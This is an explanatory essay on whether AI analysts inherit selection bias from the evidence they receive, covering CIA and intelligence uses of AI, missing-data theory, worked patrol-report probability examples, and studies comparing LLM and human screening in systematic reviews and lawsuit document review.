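# Do AI analysts inherit the blind spots of the evidence they were given?

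## Selection bias and how evidence reaches an AI analyst

On 9 April 2026, Michael Ellis, deputy director of the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), said the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. He was speaking at an event of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit concerned with technology and national security. Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* reports that AI tools inside the CIA's analytic platforms will draft key judgments, edit for clarity, compare drafts against professional standards and flag trends for human analysts. "It won't do the thinking for our analysts," Ellis said of these tools. He expects them to be on all of the CIA's analytic platforms within a couple of years, and expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

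It is unclear how independently the AI worked on that first report. Politico's story, which Simple News Channel reposted as *CIA is trusting AI to help analyze* (2026), described the report as "autonomous", and Semafor ran the headline *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). The host's summary, SCSP's *AI+Intelligence Summit*, describes it only as "AI-assisted". An attendee's account, Legal Tech Monitor's *The Silent Revolution Scaling the CIA's AI Frontier* (2026), credits the milestone to the Directorate of Operations, the branch that runs spies. If that is right, the document may have been a write-up of what a source supplied rather than a finished assessment. The report was also not a first for American intelligence as a whole. By June 2025 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite and aerial imagery, was already circulating products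 labelled "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). Its director, Frank Whitworth, said in Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* that commanders and the president need the label to assess what they are reading and ask further questions.

An AI analyst is a language model, with or without search tools, that reads evidence and writes an assessment for someone who must make a decision. It reasons from evidence that people and other programs have already chosen to gather, keep and pass on, and each of those choices can favour one answer over another. It is an open question whether using an AI analyst reduces the resulting bias or leaves it in the selection of evidence, where readers of the assessment are less likely to look.

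### Where evidence drops out

In *AI and Expertise*, a counterintelligence analyst writing under the pen name William Martin describes intelligence as a form of delegation, in which decision-makers rely on a service to observe and interpret what happens in places they cannot be. The evidence they get back is never complete. *The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an article in the CIA's journal, points out that generative AI works best with plenty of reliable data, while any issue worth an intelligence analyst's time offers only partial and often contradictory information.

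For example, a couple who want to buy a house might ask an AI analyst whether the cellar floods. It flooded once, in a wet February some years ago, and the water left a brown line on the wall. That evidence can be lost at any of five stages.

Collection, the choice and gathering of raw information, comes first. The surveyor visits on a dry day in August, shelving covers the wall, and nobody records the line. In Martin's terms, no sense organ was pointing that way, as when no officer has recruited a source in the room or no satellite has photographed the place.

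Suppose instead that the surveyor does photograph the line, but the picture stays on a phone and never enters the archive that the analyst can search. The evidence is then lost in storage, which also happens in large organisations. In a June 2026 speech, published as CIA's *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit* (2026), the agency's director, John Ratcliffe, announced an "aggressive data sprint" to standardise its data and integrate its holdings better. The need for this work suggests that the agency could not already find everything it held.

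The third stage is retrieval, the automatic search that picks a few documents from a collection and gives them to the model. The surveyor's note has reached the archive, but its wording is "historic water ingress". A search for "flooding" ranks it thirtieth, and the model receives only the top ten. Two retired CIA executives at the SCSP event, Wayne McCool and Bruce Frost, explained how AI now automates this kind of triage and search for analysts, reducing the data to a manageable amount. It does so by leaving most of the data out.

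The fourth stage is the model's own reading. This time the model has the note, on page 140 of a 200-page bundle, but overlooks it or gives it no weight because three other documents describe the cellar as dry. Even if the model notices the brown line, it may leave it out at the fifth stage, the written report, because the couple asked for one page.

A written report can also become another AI system's input. OSIRIS, a CIA platform for publicly available information, uses a language model to summarise large volumes of such material and answer users' questions about it. According to an Aspen Institute paper (2024), OSIRIS helps specialists cope with this volume but does not produce analytic products. The paper also notes that the material is itself the output of AI-powered workflows. Anything the first system leaves out is missing from the second system's input, with nothing to mark the omission.

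The file is the evidence that the analyst, human or AI, receives after collection, storage and retrieval. A gap is relevant evidence that is missing from the file. If the model misread page 140 or left the line out of its summary, a second reader with the same 200 pages can catch the mistake, but rereading them won't turn up a photograph that never left the phone. Retrieval failures fall between these two cases, because an analyst with search tools can try other search terms if something prompts it to.

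A model also has background beliefs from its training data, the text from which it learned. If it had learned about houses mainly from estate agents' listings, in which cellars are always dry, it would start with a low estimate of the chance that a particular cellar floods, and would be less likely to interpret an ambiguous stain as a sign of flooding. This bias could not be traced to a page missing from the evidence the model was given, because it came from training.

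Few of these losses have to be anyone's fault. *Judgment Under Tempo*, an essay by US naval intelligence analyst Justin Edmondson, argues that digital platforms that reward speed and legibility gradually make deeper understanding and restraint harder to sustain, and that professional practice has to allow for the selection effects built into them. Edmondson calls these pressures structural rather than intentional and says they rarely show up as immediate error.

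### Random loss and loss that depends on content

Selection bias is error that arises because the chance of a piece of evidence being seen depends on its content or source. The source matters because different sources tend to report different things. An archive that includes surveyors' notes but no tenants' complaints will have too little bad news about cellars, even if nobody meant to exclude it.

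Whether missing evidence biases an analysis depends on why it is missing. The statistician Donald Rubin classified missing data by the cause of the loss, and the online textbook section *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* gives the usual names for the classes. Data are missing completely at random when every item has the same chance of being lost, as when a surveyor drops a phone in a river and loses pictures of wet and dry walls alike. Data are missing at random, in the technical sense, when the chance of loss depends only on things the analyst can still see. For example, a surveyor might skip the cellars of newer houses. If the age of every house is on record, an analyst can still reach the right answer by comparing houses of similar age. Data are missing not at random when the chance of loss depends on the missing content itself, as when a seller deletes every picture with water in it.

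Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, showed when an analyst can ignore the process that removed the data. A Bayesian, who updates probabilities as evidence comes in, can do so if the data are missing at random and how that process works is "distinct" from the quantity under study, meaning that learning about one would reveal nothing about the other. Rubin showed that no weaker general conditions are always sufficient.

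It is easy to read too much into those conditions. In *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?*, Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) found that the literature had used the term inconsistently for decades, and warned that practitioners may take it as general permission to ignore missing data. They also noted that nobody can interpret the observed values without a record of which values are missing. A survey spreadsheet has such a record because unanswered questions appear as blank cells. This matters for AI analysts because a folder of reports or a page of search results has no equivalent, so an analyst given ten documents sees no sign that an eleventh is missing.

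### Six reports from twenty patrols

Suppose soldiers patrol past a site that may be active. Each patrol reports either activity or none. If the site is active, 60% of patrols report activity; if it is not, 30% still do, because people misjudge lights and parked lorries. An officer forwards the positive reports and throws the others away. Six reports reach the analyst.

Taken at face value, the six positive reports are strong evidence that the site is active. Each is twice as likely at an active site as at an inactive one (0.6 ÷ 0.3), so if the patrols make their mistakes independently, all six together are 2⁶ = 64 times as likely. Even starting odds then become 64 to 1 in favour of "active", a probability of about 98%.

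Now suppose there were 20 patrols. The 14 that reported nothing are also evidence. A patrol reports nothing 40% of the time at an active site and 70% of the time at an inactive one, so each silent patrol multiplies the odds by 0.4 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.57. The odds that the site is active become 64 × (0.4/0.7)¹⁴, or about 0.025. That is roughly 40 to 1 against, a probability of 2.5%. A rougher check supports this conclusion. Twenty patrols past an inactive site would produce six false alarms on average, while an active site would produce twelve reports.

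| Patrols in all | Silent patrols | Odds in favour of "active" | Probability, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 64 | 98% |
| 8 | 2 | 21 | 95% |
| 10 | 4 | 6.8 | 87% |
| 13 | 7 | 1.3 | 56% |
| 14 | 8 | 0.73 | 42% |
| 20 | 14 | 0.025 | 2.5% |

The six reports favor one conclusion if there were 13 or fewer patrols and the opposite if there were 14 or more. The file doesn't give the number of patrols, and even a perfect reasoner couldn't work it out from the reports. It does help to know that the officer passes on only positive reports. An analyst who knows this, and who thinks any number of patrols from 6 to 20 is equally likely whatever the state of the site, should put the odds at about 1.1 to 1, or 53%, which is close to where the analyst began. Without the number of patrols, six reports that looked nearly conclusive provide almost no information.

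Random loss has a different effect. Suppose the officer forwards everything, but a faulty radio destroys half the messages regardless of their content. Of the 20 reports, about three positive and seven negative ones survive, which puts the probability of "active" at about 14%. The analyst is less certain than the full record would warrant, but still correctly judges "active" to be less likely than not.

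More reports from the same officer make the error worse. After 40 patrols past the same inactive site, the analyst will have received about 12 positive reports. The naive odds of activity rise to 2¹², or 4,096 to 1, which is a probability above 99.9%. On the full record, the probability is below 0.1%. More observations reduce chance errors, which average out, but they don't reduce an error that every observation shares, and they still make the analyst more confident.

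Companies that run chatbots face the same problem with the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. If a chatbot satisfies 80% of its users, but dissatisfied users are ten times as likely to leave a rating, only 29% of the ratings will be favourable. Collecting more ratings makes the 29% estimate more precise but doesn't bring it closer to 80%. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, simulated this sort of feedback on a public dataset, using scores from GPT-4, by now an old model, in place of the true quality of each answer. The plain average was off by 25 to 43 percentage points, depending on the strength of the bias. A statistical model that also used rough outside information about how often satisfied and dissatisfied users respond was off by 4 to 13 points. Without that information, every version of the correction they tried was off by 22 to 33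 points.

The proposed explanation for the failure is that many different combinations of quality and response rate fit the same clicks equally well, so no model, however sophisticated, can identify the right one from the clicks alone. The experiment used simulated bias and one dataset, so the exact sizes of the errors are unlikely to generalize far. But the reasoning applies in general. Correcting the bias requires knowing how the evidence was filtered, and the filtered evidence seldom contains that information.

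### Conditioning on the selection

In all of these cases, the analyst should condition on how the evidence was selected as well as on its content. In the patrol example, the analyst has learned both that six patrols reported activity and that an officer with a certain habit passed on those six reports and nothing else.

Grünwald and Halpern illustrate the point in *Updating Probabilities* with an old puzzle. Two of three prisoners, a, b and c, will die, and each is equally likely to be spared. Prisoner a asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will die, and the jailer names b. The jailer could have named someone no matter who was spared. What a should believe therefore depends on how the jailer chooses when both b and c will die, which a cannot learn from the name alone. If the jailer tosses a coin, a's chance of survival is still one third, although it may seem to have risen to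 one half because only a and c can now be spared. If the jailer avoids naming c whenever possible, a's chance is one half. If that same jailer had named c, b would have to be the one spared, and a would be certain to die.

Their paper states that one may ignore the jailer's habits exactly when the message was equally likely in every state of the world that it leaves open. They show that this condition holds fairly rarely. They also concede that it is often unclear what the messenger might have said instead, and that sometimes the need to ask becomes clear only after the message has arrived.

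Economists encountered the problem in wage data. Researchers observe wages only for people who have jobs, and those who would earn little are more likely to stay out of work, so observed wages are a distorted guide to what everyone else would earn. Heckman (1979), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, treated the distortion as a variable missing from the equation and tested the approach on women's labour supply. The method first estimates each person's chance of entering the sample, then uses that estimate to correct the main analysis. The first step requires some information about the women without jobs, so this correction also depends on information from outside the filtered sample.

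Philosophers derive the principle from the requirement of total evidence. Schurz, who credits Rudolf Carnap's 1950 work among others, states the requirement this way: a rational estimate of a hypothesis's probability must take in all the relevant evidence available. How a fact arrived is relevant evidence, so an estimate that leaves it out breaks the rule. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, on the site Read the Sequences, gives an example. A coin favours either heads or tails by two to one. Someone flips it ten times and announces that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. The probability that the coin favours heads could now be almost anything, depending on why the speaker mentioned those three flips.

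Yudkowsky also warns against the opposite mistake of dismissing any unwelcome evidence because somebody selected it. The patrol table shows why this is a mistake. If there had been only eight patrols, the officer would have filtered the reports in the same way, and the site would still be active with 95% probability. Knowing that a filter exists is therefore a reason to ask how much it removed, not to discard the six reports.

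The requirement of total evidence covers only the relevant evidence "at our disposal", as *In Defense of the Requirement of Total Evidence* (2022) puts it. This limit matters a good deal for AI analysts. An analyst who receives six reports and is told nothing about the officer will answer 98%, which complies fully with the requirement and is reasonable given that evidence, but is badly wrong. Selection neglect is a different failing, in which someone draws conclusions from a file without allowing for how it was chosen. People in experiments often do this even when they can see the filter. Careful reasoning can cure selection neglect, but an analyst who has no information about the filter needs somebody to add it to the file. In the patrol case, one line would be enough: "20 patrols passed the site." This line describes the file's coverage, meaning the part of the question's scope where the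 file would show something if there were anything to show.

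## Three views of what AI does to selection bias

An analyst holding six positive patrol reports needs the 14 silent ones, or at least a note that they exist. People who write about AI in intelligence work disagree on whether it makes the analyst more likely to get them. Some expect AI to reduce selection bias, because a machine can read what people have no time for. Others expect it to move the bias into databases, search rankings and training data, where fewer people will look for it. A third view is that neither outcome is inevitable, and that the result depends on what designers make a system record and what they reward it for. Most of these writers are practitioners arguing from experience, with little measurement, and several make points that support more than one view.

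### Reading what people have no time for

The argument that AI reduces bias starts with the volume of data. By 2023 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency was taking in 70,000 new data points a second, according to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, *case for analytic tradecraft reform*. Cooper, a US Army intelligence officer, writes in *AI and Intelligence Analysis* (2024) that some of what American agencies collect still "falls on the floor" unexamined. Cooper also cites an estimate that the world has 7,164 languages, most of which any given analyst cannot read. Analysts with too much to read have to choose, and they tend to choose according to habit, language and expectation.

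The fullest version of the argument is in *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), which the nonprofit SCSP wrote with the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) after workshops in Washington and Canberra. A typical assessment supports its central argument with a few strong pieces of evidence. Analysts gather and weigh that evidence largely by hand, which in SCSP's view makes them more likely to miss key evidence, such as an item that contradicts the argument. They can also become attached to a conclusion they have already published and interpret new evidence as supporting it. A language model can hold more material at once, so it might find the contradicting item and keep checking the published conclusion against new evidence. SCSP tentatively suggests that language models could also be better than analysts at weighing large amounts of information "without cherry picking based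 on pre-existing biases".

The US National Academies described the idea earlier, imagining AI agents and human analysts working together to monitor large volumes of data and mine archives more comprehensively than people could alone. IARPA, the American intelligence community's research agency, has since funded a similar tool through REASON, a programme it launched in 2023. According to *LLMs to Fill the Void*, the software points analysts to relevant information they have not yet considered, including evidence against their conclusion.

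AI might also test more explanations than people do. An analyst using a method called analysis of competing hypotheses lists several explanations for an event and checks which fits the evidence best. The method is meant to stop people from collecting support for a favourite, but it takes a long time, and SCSP notes that many analysts skip it when they don't think it necessary. According to The Cipher Brief's article on tradecraft, AI tools can now test alternative hypotheses "at scale".

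If all this is right, an agency that does without AI is accepting a bias it could avoid. Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024), in *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, come close to saying so. They work at the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of Britain's Alan Turing Institute, and wrote for the British government's Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. British standards require an intelligence assessment to be comprehensive. Hughes and colleagues warn that choosing not to use AI risks breaching that requirement, because AI can process far more data than people can.

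Commercial pressure also gives agencies a reason to adopt AI before anyone has settled what it does to the evidence. Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, argues in *Software-Defined Intelligence* that agencies face growing pressure to change radically if they are to meet their customers' demands, and could become obsolete before they realize it. The paper proposes investments and policy changes to prevent this, though its argument is about keeping up rather than about bias.

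How much machine reading would help depends on whether the missing evidence can still be read. Suppose the officer in the patrol example put the 14 silent reports in a drawer that no analyst had time to open. A machine that read them would have all 20 reports and would reach the right answer. If the officer burned them, the machine would have the same six reports as everyone else, though it would read them faster.

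Testing more hypotheses has the same limit. The six reports will mislead a tool that compares only "active" with "inactive", however carefully it works. To do better, it has to test a hypothesis about the officer as well as the site, and it still needs the number of patrols to settle the question.

SCSP wrote when GPT-4o and Claude 3 were leading models, and it listed weak reasoning and invented facts among their limitations. Models have since become much better at reasoning, which strengthens the case for machine reading but does not help with documents that never reach them.

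Intelligence officers at the workshops worried instead that an AI system could select too well. If it screens out everything except the most relevant items, analysts lose the marginal material from which they learn a subject. SCSP records the officers' view that this material helps them spot undervalued connections and emerging trends. An analyst who has never seen the marginal reports would also find it hard to notice when the system starts leaving out important ones.

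### Choices that fewer people see

Eli Talbert describes a small case of this in War on the Rocks (2026), a national security magazine. In a training exercise, an AI system watched a hotel's surveillance feeds to track members of the opposing team. One of them left by a side exit with their head lowered, wearing a simple disguise. This did not match the patterns the model had learned, so the system ranked that camera's feed lower and more confident matches from elsewhere higher. The camera had recorded the evidence and the system had processed it, but the feed became less likely to reach a person because of what it showed, which is selection bias in the strict sense.

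One exercise is little evidence of how often this happens, but it shows that an informed opponent can avoid whatever a system ranks highly, so the loss need not be accidental. Talbert also worries about the people who receive the ranking, and considers "The AI already checked that" one of the most dangerous phrases in an operations centre, because the person who accepts it has stopped evaluating the target and only confirms that the system has done so.

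Hughes and colleagues are concerned about agencies that don't use AI, but they see a similar danger in using it to summarise or triage. A system tuned to familiar data may search for a needle "in the same haystack repeatedly" instead of looking across the whole field. They also say the bias could reinforce itself, because a biased model influences what an agency collects next, the new data share the bias, and the model then assigns higher confidence to its predictions.

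A small example shows how fast such a loop can work. Suppose two sites are equally active, and a patrol past either one has a 60% chance of reporting activity. After ten patrols past each site, the north site happens to have six reports and the south site four. An AI system then sends every new patrol to the site with more reports. The next 20 patrols all go north and produce about 12 more reports. The file now contains about 18 reports from the north and four from the south, so the north site looks more than four times as active.

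Someone who knew the patrol counts would be harder to mislead. They would see that 30 patrols in the north produced 18 reports and ten in the south produced four. If each patrol in the south also had a 60% chance of producing a report, ten patrols would produce four or fewer about one time in six, so the difference could easily be luck. Without the counts, every new report seems to confirm that the system was right to focus on the north.

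Training can have a similar effect, because a model trained on an agency's own finished reports learns whatever slant those reports had. Its output can then be used to train later models. Cooper expects AI to help with volume but thinks it does little about analysts' bias, and proposes scrubbing the training data so that it represents sound, validated analysis. But someone has to decide which past reports count as sound, and an analyst who inherits the model will probably never see that decision.

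The convenience of AI tools may add to the problem. One government official told Hughes and colleagues, in effect, that an AI tool can return an expected answer so much faster than other methods that people pay less attention to alternative sources. This fits Edmondson's warning about digital platforms that reward speed.

*Language Machines* (Barnes, 2026), a review in the CIA's journal of Leif Weatherby's book of the same name, takes the most critical view. Weatherby treats language models as machines for reproducing the cultural assumptions in their training data. Barnes, a retired CIA officer who taught analytic methods, writes that their text "deceives through its very polish". Analysts learn to judge a source by asking who wrote it and why, but that question has no useful answer when a language model wrote the report. The report is still biased, but the bias comes from the training data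 and from statistical relationships that nobody can fully trace. An examiner can see which words in the input the model gave weight to, but not why.

Barnes would therefore let analysts use language models to brainstorm and challenge assumptions, but never to make final estimates. Relying on them for conclusions would be "professional malpractice". Barnes thinks better engineering would not change this, because the problem is the limits on what anyone can know about how a model produced its output.

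Parts of this argument are persuasive. When one analyst reads selectively, a colleague with different habits may catch the mistake. If both rely on the same model, they share its omissions, so a second opinion adds little beyond confidence.

Barnes's claim that the bias cannot be studied is less convincing. The same review recommends collecting a model's errors and using them to map the assumptions in its training data. Analysts can start to allow for a bias once they have mapped it. Researchers can also run a model on a thousand altered versions of a file to see which omissions change its answer, a test no human analyst would complete. Human reading is also hard to inspect, because people seldom record which reports they skipped and may not know why they did.

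### What the system records and what earns it a reward

The hopes and fears about AI mostly concern different stages in the handling of evidence. SCSP is concerned with readers who have too much to read, while Hughes, Barnes and Talbert worry about what happens to evidence before a person reads it. Both can be right, because each stage filters what the previous one let through, so their effects multiply.

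As an invented example, suppose that documents contradicting an agency's established view are half as likely as supporting ones to enter its archive, and that a busy analyst is also half as likely to read them. A contradicting document is then a quarter as likely as a supporting one to influence the assessment. An AI analyst that reads the whole archive evenly removes the second filter and raises this figure to a half. But if it reads only the results of a search engine that is a third as likely to return contradicting documents, the figure falls to a sixth, which is worse than the human analyst's. The same model could therefore reduce bias in one system and increase it in another.

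Some practitioners have started to design with this in mind. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle*, written by people who are building such a system, proposes keeping the whole record of an analysis instead of only the finished report. The record shows each item's source, how the system found it, and what analysts decided about it. The system also stores every judgment as the analyst first made it, so that people can later check it against events.

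One way to score those judgments is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over many judgments. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst. The analyst who gave a 98% chance that the inactive site was active would score 0.96, while one who knew about the officer's habit and said 53% would score 0.28. A run of scores like 0.96 on questions that depend on one source is a reason to ask how that source picks its reports. The practitioners expect their records to reveal gaps in collection over time in roughly this way. They acknowledge that the design alone does not make analysts more accurate, and that they have not yet shown long-term results.

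Another difficulty is that a record of everything the system found doesn't list what it passed over, so users may learn of a gap only after a judgment has gone wrong. SCSP suggests that people who cannot follow how an AI system reached its findings might spot-check randomly selected inputs, and this could help here.

The same check would work on documents that a system has rejected. Suppose it discards 10,000 and a person reads 200 of them, chosen at random. If four are relevant (2%), the system has probably discarded about 200 relevant documents. If none is relevant, the true share is very likely below 1.5%, which still allows for up to 150 lost documents. A report could state either result in one sentence. But the check cannot find anything that never entered the archive.

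To do that, the system would have to influence collection. SCSP foresees AI agents that identify critical gaps in information about, say, a foreign military base, send requests to the units that manage satellites and intercepts, and draft cables to guide human collectors. This is SCSP's only proposal that could recover evidence nobody has gathered. It also gives a model the power over collection that worries Hughes and colleagues. Such an agent would correct the imbalance if it looked for the places with the fewest patrols, but if it asked for more of what it already predicts, it would behave like the system that kept sending patrols north.

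Rewards matter too, because a model learns to do what scores well. Suppose an AI analyst takes the officer's habit into account and puts the chance of "active" at 53%. Its trainers give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or a reply that it needs the number of patrols. Answering "active" then scores 0.53 points on average and requesting the number scores none, so training will favour the confident guess. If a wrong answer instead loses two points, guessing loses 0.41 points on average and requesting the number becomes the better choice. The model's evidence and ability are the same in both cases. Readers who prefer reports that sound complete would unintentionally apply the first scoring rule.

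The practitioners in The Cipher Brief agree with Barnes that a model's account of its own reasoning can't be trusted as a record of how it reached a conclusion, so they leave the central judgments to people. But much of what a reader needs to know about coverage does not depend on such an account. Ordinary software can log which archives a search covered, for which dates and in which languages, and how many documents it returned. Such a log would have been enough in the patrol example, where the missing fact was a number, though it would not meet Barnes's demand for full transparency.

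Hughes and colleagues recommend a formal accreditation programme for AI systems used in intelligence, which would include a record of each system's inherent bias and what its developers have done about it. They also want developers to ask how their data were obtained and whether the data have gaps. But they warn that checking AI output by hand could use up the time the AI saved.

### The questions that divide them

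Much of the disagreement depends on how much evidence agencies hold but have not read. If the decisive document is usually in the archive, an AI analyst that reads more will find it more often, and the enthusiasts are largely right. But reading more will mainly raise confidence in the conclusions if the agency usually never received that document. The answer could well differ between a police force with rooms full of unread statements and an agency studying a closed country.

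People draw different lessons from past intelligence failures. Cooper holds that the trouble typically lies in analysis rather than in too little collection, and doubts that new collection systems are necessarily the answer. Skiadas (2025), in *AI as a Strategic Force Multiplier*, likewise writes that surprise often came less from missing information than from poor synthesis of what was available. If so, an analyst that reads the existing evidence better would help. But missing evidence and poor analysis can't always be separated. An analyst who has no reports from one region and takes that as reassuring lacks evidence and has also misread the evidence at hand.

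Selection bias also depends on what evidence retrieval and training data leave out, and whether the omissions favour one answer. For example, a search may miss documents written in an unfamiliar language. An analyst who suspects this can search again, but usually cannot see what a model never learned.

The models' own behaviour also matters. A good human analyst given six positive reports and no negative ones might ask how many patrols there were. If AI analysts reliably ask such questions unprompted, hidden filters become less dangerous, because the reader at least learns that something may be missing. If they ask only when someone suggests it, the person writing the request still has to think of the problem.

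A model that does not notice gaps in its evidence unprompted might be trained to report them. A test of that training would have to include complete files as well as incomplete ones, because a warning that appears every time does not help readers tell the two apart. The test would also have to show that the model had learned to check coverage in general, not just to recognise the kinds of gap it was trained on. Barnes doubts that engineering can fix the underlying problem, and success on such a test could be the most direct evidence against that view.

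The remaining uncertainty is how decision-makers will respond to the warning. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (Pfaff, 2026) counts assessing confidence and surfacing dissent among analysts' central tasks, but a deadline may leave little time to consider a warning about a gap. In research by Hughes and colleagues, which included a simulated crisis with 16 senior British officials, decision-makers wanted a high level of assurance before acting on AI-assisted intelligence, and trusted it more when other sources agreed. Hughes and colleagues expect that this demand for assurance may weaken as officials get used to AI, to the point where special briefings on its limitations might become unnecessary.

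## What is gained when AI reads the whole file

Measuring whether AI finds evidence that people miss requires someone to have worked out what there was to find. Systematic reviews and document disclosure in lawsuits come close to meeting this condition. Researchers writing a systematic review, which gathers every study on a question, judge each of thousands of search results. Lawyers in a lawsuit must hand over every document that fits an agreed description, and they can check their work against a random sample. Recall is the share of all relevant documents that a reader finds, and precision is the share of the selected documents that are relevant. Both measures are needed because a reader who selects everything has perfect recall but saves nobody any work.

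### Screening papers for systematic reviews

*Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (2025) introduced otto-SR, a workflow that used GPT-4.1 to screen papers. On 32,357 records from five reviews, otto-SR found 96.7% of the relevant studies, while graduate-level researchers found 81.7%. It wrongly selected about 21 of every 1,000 irrelevant records, compared with 19 for the researchers.

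The system then redid 12 reviews from Cochrane, a publisher of medical evidence. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* reports that the system found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews. Some of the extra studies may have been published after the original reviews, because the system was also updating them. At least in medicine, reading more studies can change a review's findings. After people had checked the results, two reviews gained a statistically significant finding and one lost it.

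An older test supports the same conclusion. In *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles*, the best model found every relevant record in a set of 800, while the best human found 77.5% of them. But the experimenters used those same 800 records to choose their prompts, which gave the models an advantage.

The advantage disappeared on a question that was harder to define. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig, 2026) compared ways of screening for studies of what a person's gaze means to other people. A paper could use eye tracking throughout and still be irrelevant. The lead reviewer, a team of four students and several commercial models each judged the same 1,131 titles and abstracts. Of the 316 papers that proved eligible, the lead reviewer found 82.9%, the students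 found 82.3%, and GPT-5.4 found 82.6% when it received about 100 records at a time. At that batch size, GPT-5.4 also passed on about as many records for full reading as the people did.

When GPT-5.4 received all 1,131 records in one file, its recall fell to 66.8%. Gemini 3's fell from 77.2% to 66.1%. The experiment doesn't show why, because it did not vary batch size alone. Still, a model may read records less well when it gets them all at once than when it gets them in portions.

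Figalová and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 a second time with the same instructions. Recall hardly changed, but 29 eligible papers passed only one of the two runs. Their counts also show how often different screeners missed the same papers. If the misses were unrelated, both screeners in each pair in the table would have missed the same nine or ten of the 316.

| Pair of screeners | Eligible papers that both missed |
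|---|---|
| Lead reviewer and student team | 6 |
| Lead reviewer and GPT-5.4 | 9 |
| Student team and GPT-5.4 | 20 |
| GPT-5.4 and its repeat run | 40 |

The repeat run supports the earlier concern about second opinions from a shared model. However, the number of misses reported for the two human workflows is probably too low, because the researchers checked a paper's eligibility only if at least one of four screeners, two human and two AI, had passed it. A paper that all four rejected was not counted as a miss. A later GPT-5.4 run picked out 13 of the 209 records that all four had rejected, and two of those seemed to deserve a full reading.

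Claims of perfect recall need the same care. In *SciLitBench*, Zabaleta and Lin (2026) tested 22 models with downloadable weights on a review of 42,981 records. By combining several models' votes, they found every relevant record in their test set at a precision of 27.5%. Accepting 95% recall raised precision to 45%. But the test set was only part of a hand-labelled sample of 2,000 records, of which just 52 were relevant. When they applied the method to the rest of the collection, it discarded 36,816 records. They read 500 of these at random and found two relevant ones. At that rate, the method had discarded about 150 relevant papers while finding 1,767, for a recall of about 92%. Because this estimate rests on only two papers, the true loss could be under 20 or over 500.

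Cheap AI reading can also replace much of the cruder keyword search that reviewers usually run on a database before anyone reads anything. Tran, Grana Possamai and colleagues (2025), in *Using large language models to directly screen electronic databases*, skipped most of that search and had GPT-4o-mini, a small model even then, read 6,377 abstracts about diabetes. It found all 210 randomised trials, with 870 false alarms. A standard keyword filter found 209, with 1,988 false alarms. The filter missed a trial whose abstract said "RCT" but contained no word beginning with "random". At the price they paid, reading all 179,000 abstracts that the database added for one month would have cost about $90. They describe the task as relatively simple, and spotting a trial is easier than deciding whether a paper is about the meaning of gaze.

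Models still tend to miss documents that need interpretation. *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model* lists borderline cases and nuanced criteria among the known difficulties, and adds that a model may favour randomised trials over observational studies if its training data contained more of them. That would itself be a selection bias, since the two kinds of study can disagree. Recall also depends on the model. Across the five reviews in *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews*, recall on titles and abstracts ranged from 77% to 100% among three older models.

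A model can also select the right paper and then fail to extract its contents. The best models that Zabaleta and Lin tested recovered only 30% of the evaluation results that human readers had recorded, and 25% of the limitations. The models in that study were 97% accurate on the year of publication. Otto-SR did far better on its own extraction task, with 93.1% accuracy against 79.7% for people, so the result depends heavily on the model and on what it has to extract. The poor score on limitations is more worrying here because researchers often state in a paper's limitations whom they failed to reach, and a summary that omits this also omits how the evidence was filtered.

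### Documents in lawsuits

In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave published a comparison of two ways to review 45,004 documents from a public archive about the opioid industry. One review used a generative AI tool from the software company Relativity. In the other, 24 people worked with an older machine-learning tool that ranks documents by learning from reviewers' decisions. A document counted as relevant only if it showed compliance with, violation of, or reckless disregard of federal rules on controlled substances and drug marketing. An expert who had not seen either set of results read 1,000 randomly chosen documents and judged 73 relevant.

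The AI tool found 64 of the 73 (88%) and the human team found 47 (64%). The tool also wrongly selected about 160 documents in the sample, compared with about 73 for the team. Keeling, one of the study's authors, reports in *Results Are In*, a summary on Relativity's own website, that the AI review took 18 hours of attorney time and the team's review took 1,123.

Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed the data and concluded that the two reviews involved different tasks. The team's result counted a document only if the ranking tool put it forward and a junior lawyer then approved it, while the AI tool's selections needed no approval. The junior lawyers rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered relevant, so no tool could have achieved recall above about 66% if its selections needed their approval. When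 that requirement was applied to both reviews, the AI tool's recall was 59.5%, slightly below the ranking tool's 64%.

Without the lawyers' approval, the older tool reached 97.2% recall against the AI tool's 88%. This comparison is not quite fair either, because the older tool's list contained three quarters of the archive. A fairer comparison is with a different machine-learning method, about ten years old, which Cormack and Grossman trained on 2,000 of the junior lawyers' decisions. It roughly matched the AI tool and ran in eight seconds once the documents were prepared. Much of the apparent gain from generative AI therefore came from removing human readers who disagreed with the expert, and a simpler program could have achieved that gain.

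Disagreement like this also limits the meaning of any recall figure. The expert rejected 61% of what the junior lawyers approved. The expert later saw the AI tool's reasons for selecting 151 documents that the expert had rejected, and changed ten of those decisions. Cameron points out in *Gen AI TAR* that the expert's first reading therefore missed at least 10 of 83 relevant documents, unless the AI tool's reasoning was persuasive but wrong. Nobody tested whether that reasoning could also have led the expert to reverse correct decisions.

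Cameron also notes that the human team's own quality check put the share of relevant documents it had found at 100%, while the random sample put it at 64%. When a reviewer wrongly rejected a document, the ranking tool learned from that mistake, and the standard check could not detect the error. Anyone relying on the check would have had no reason to look for the missing third.

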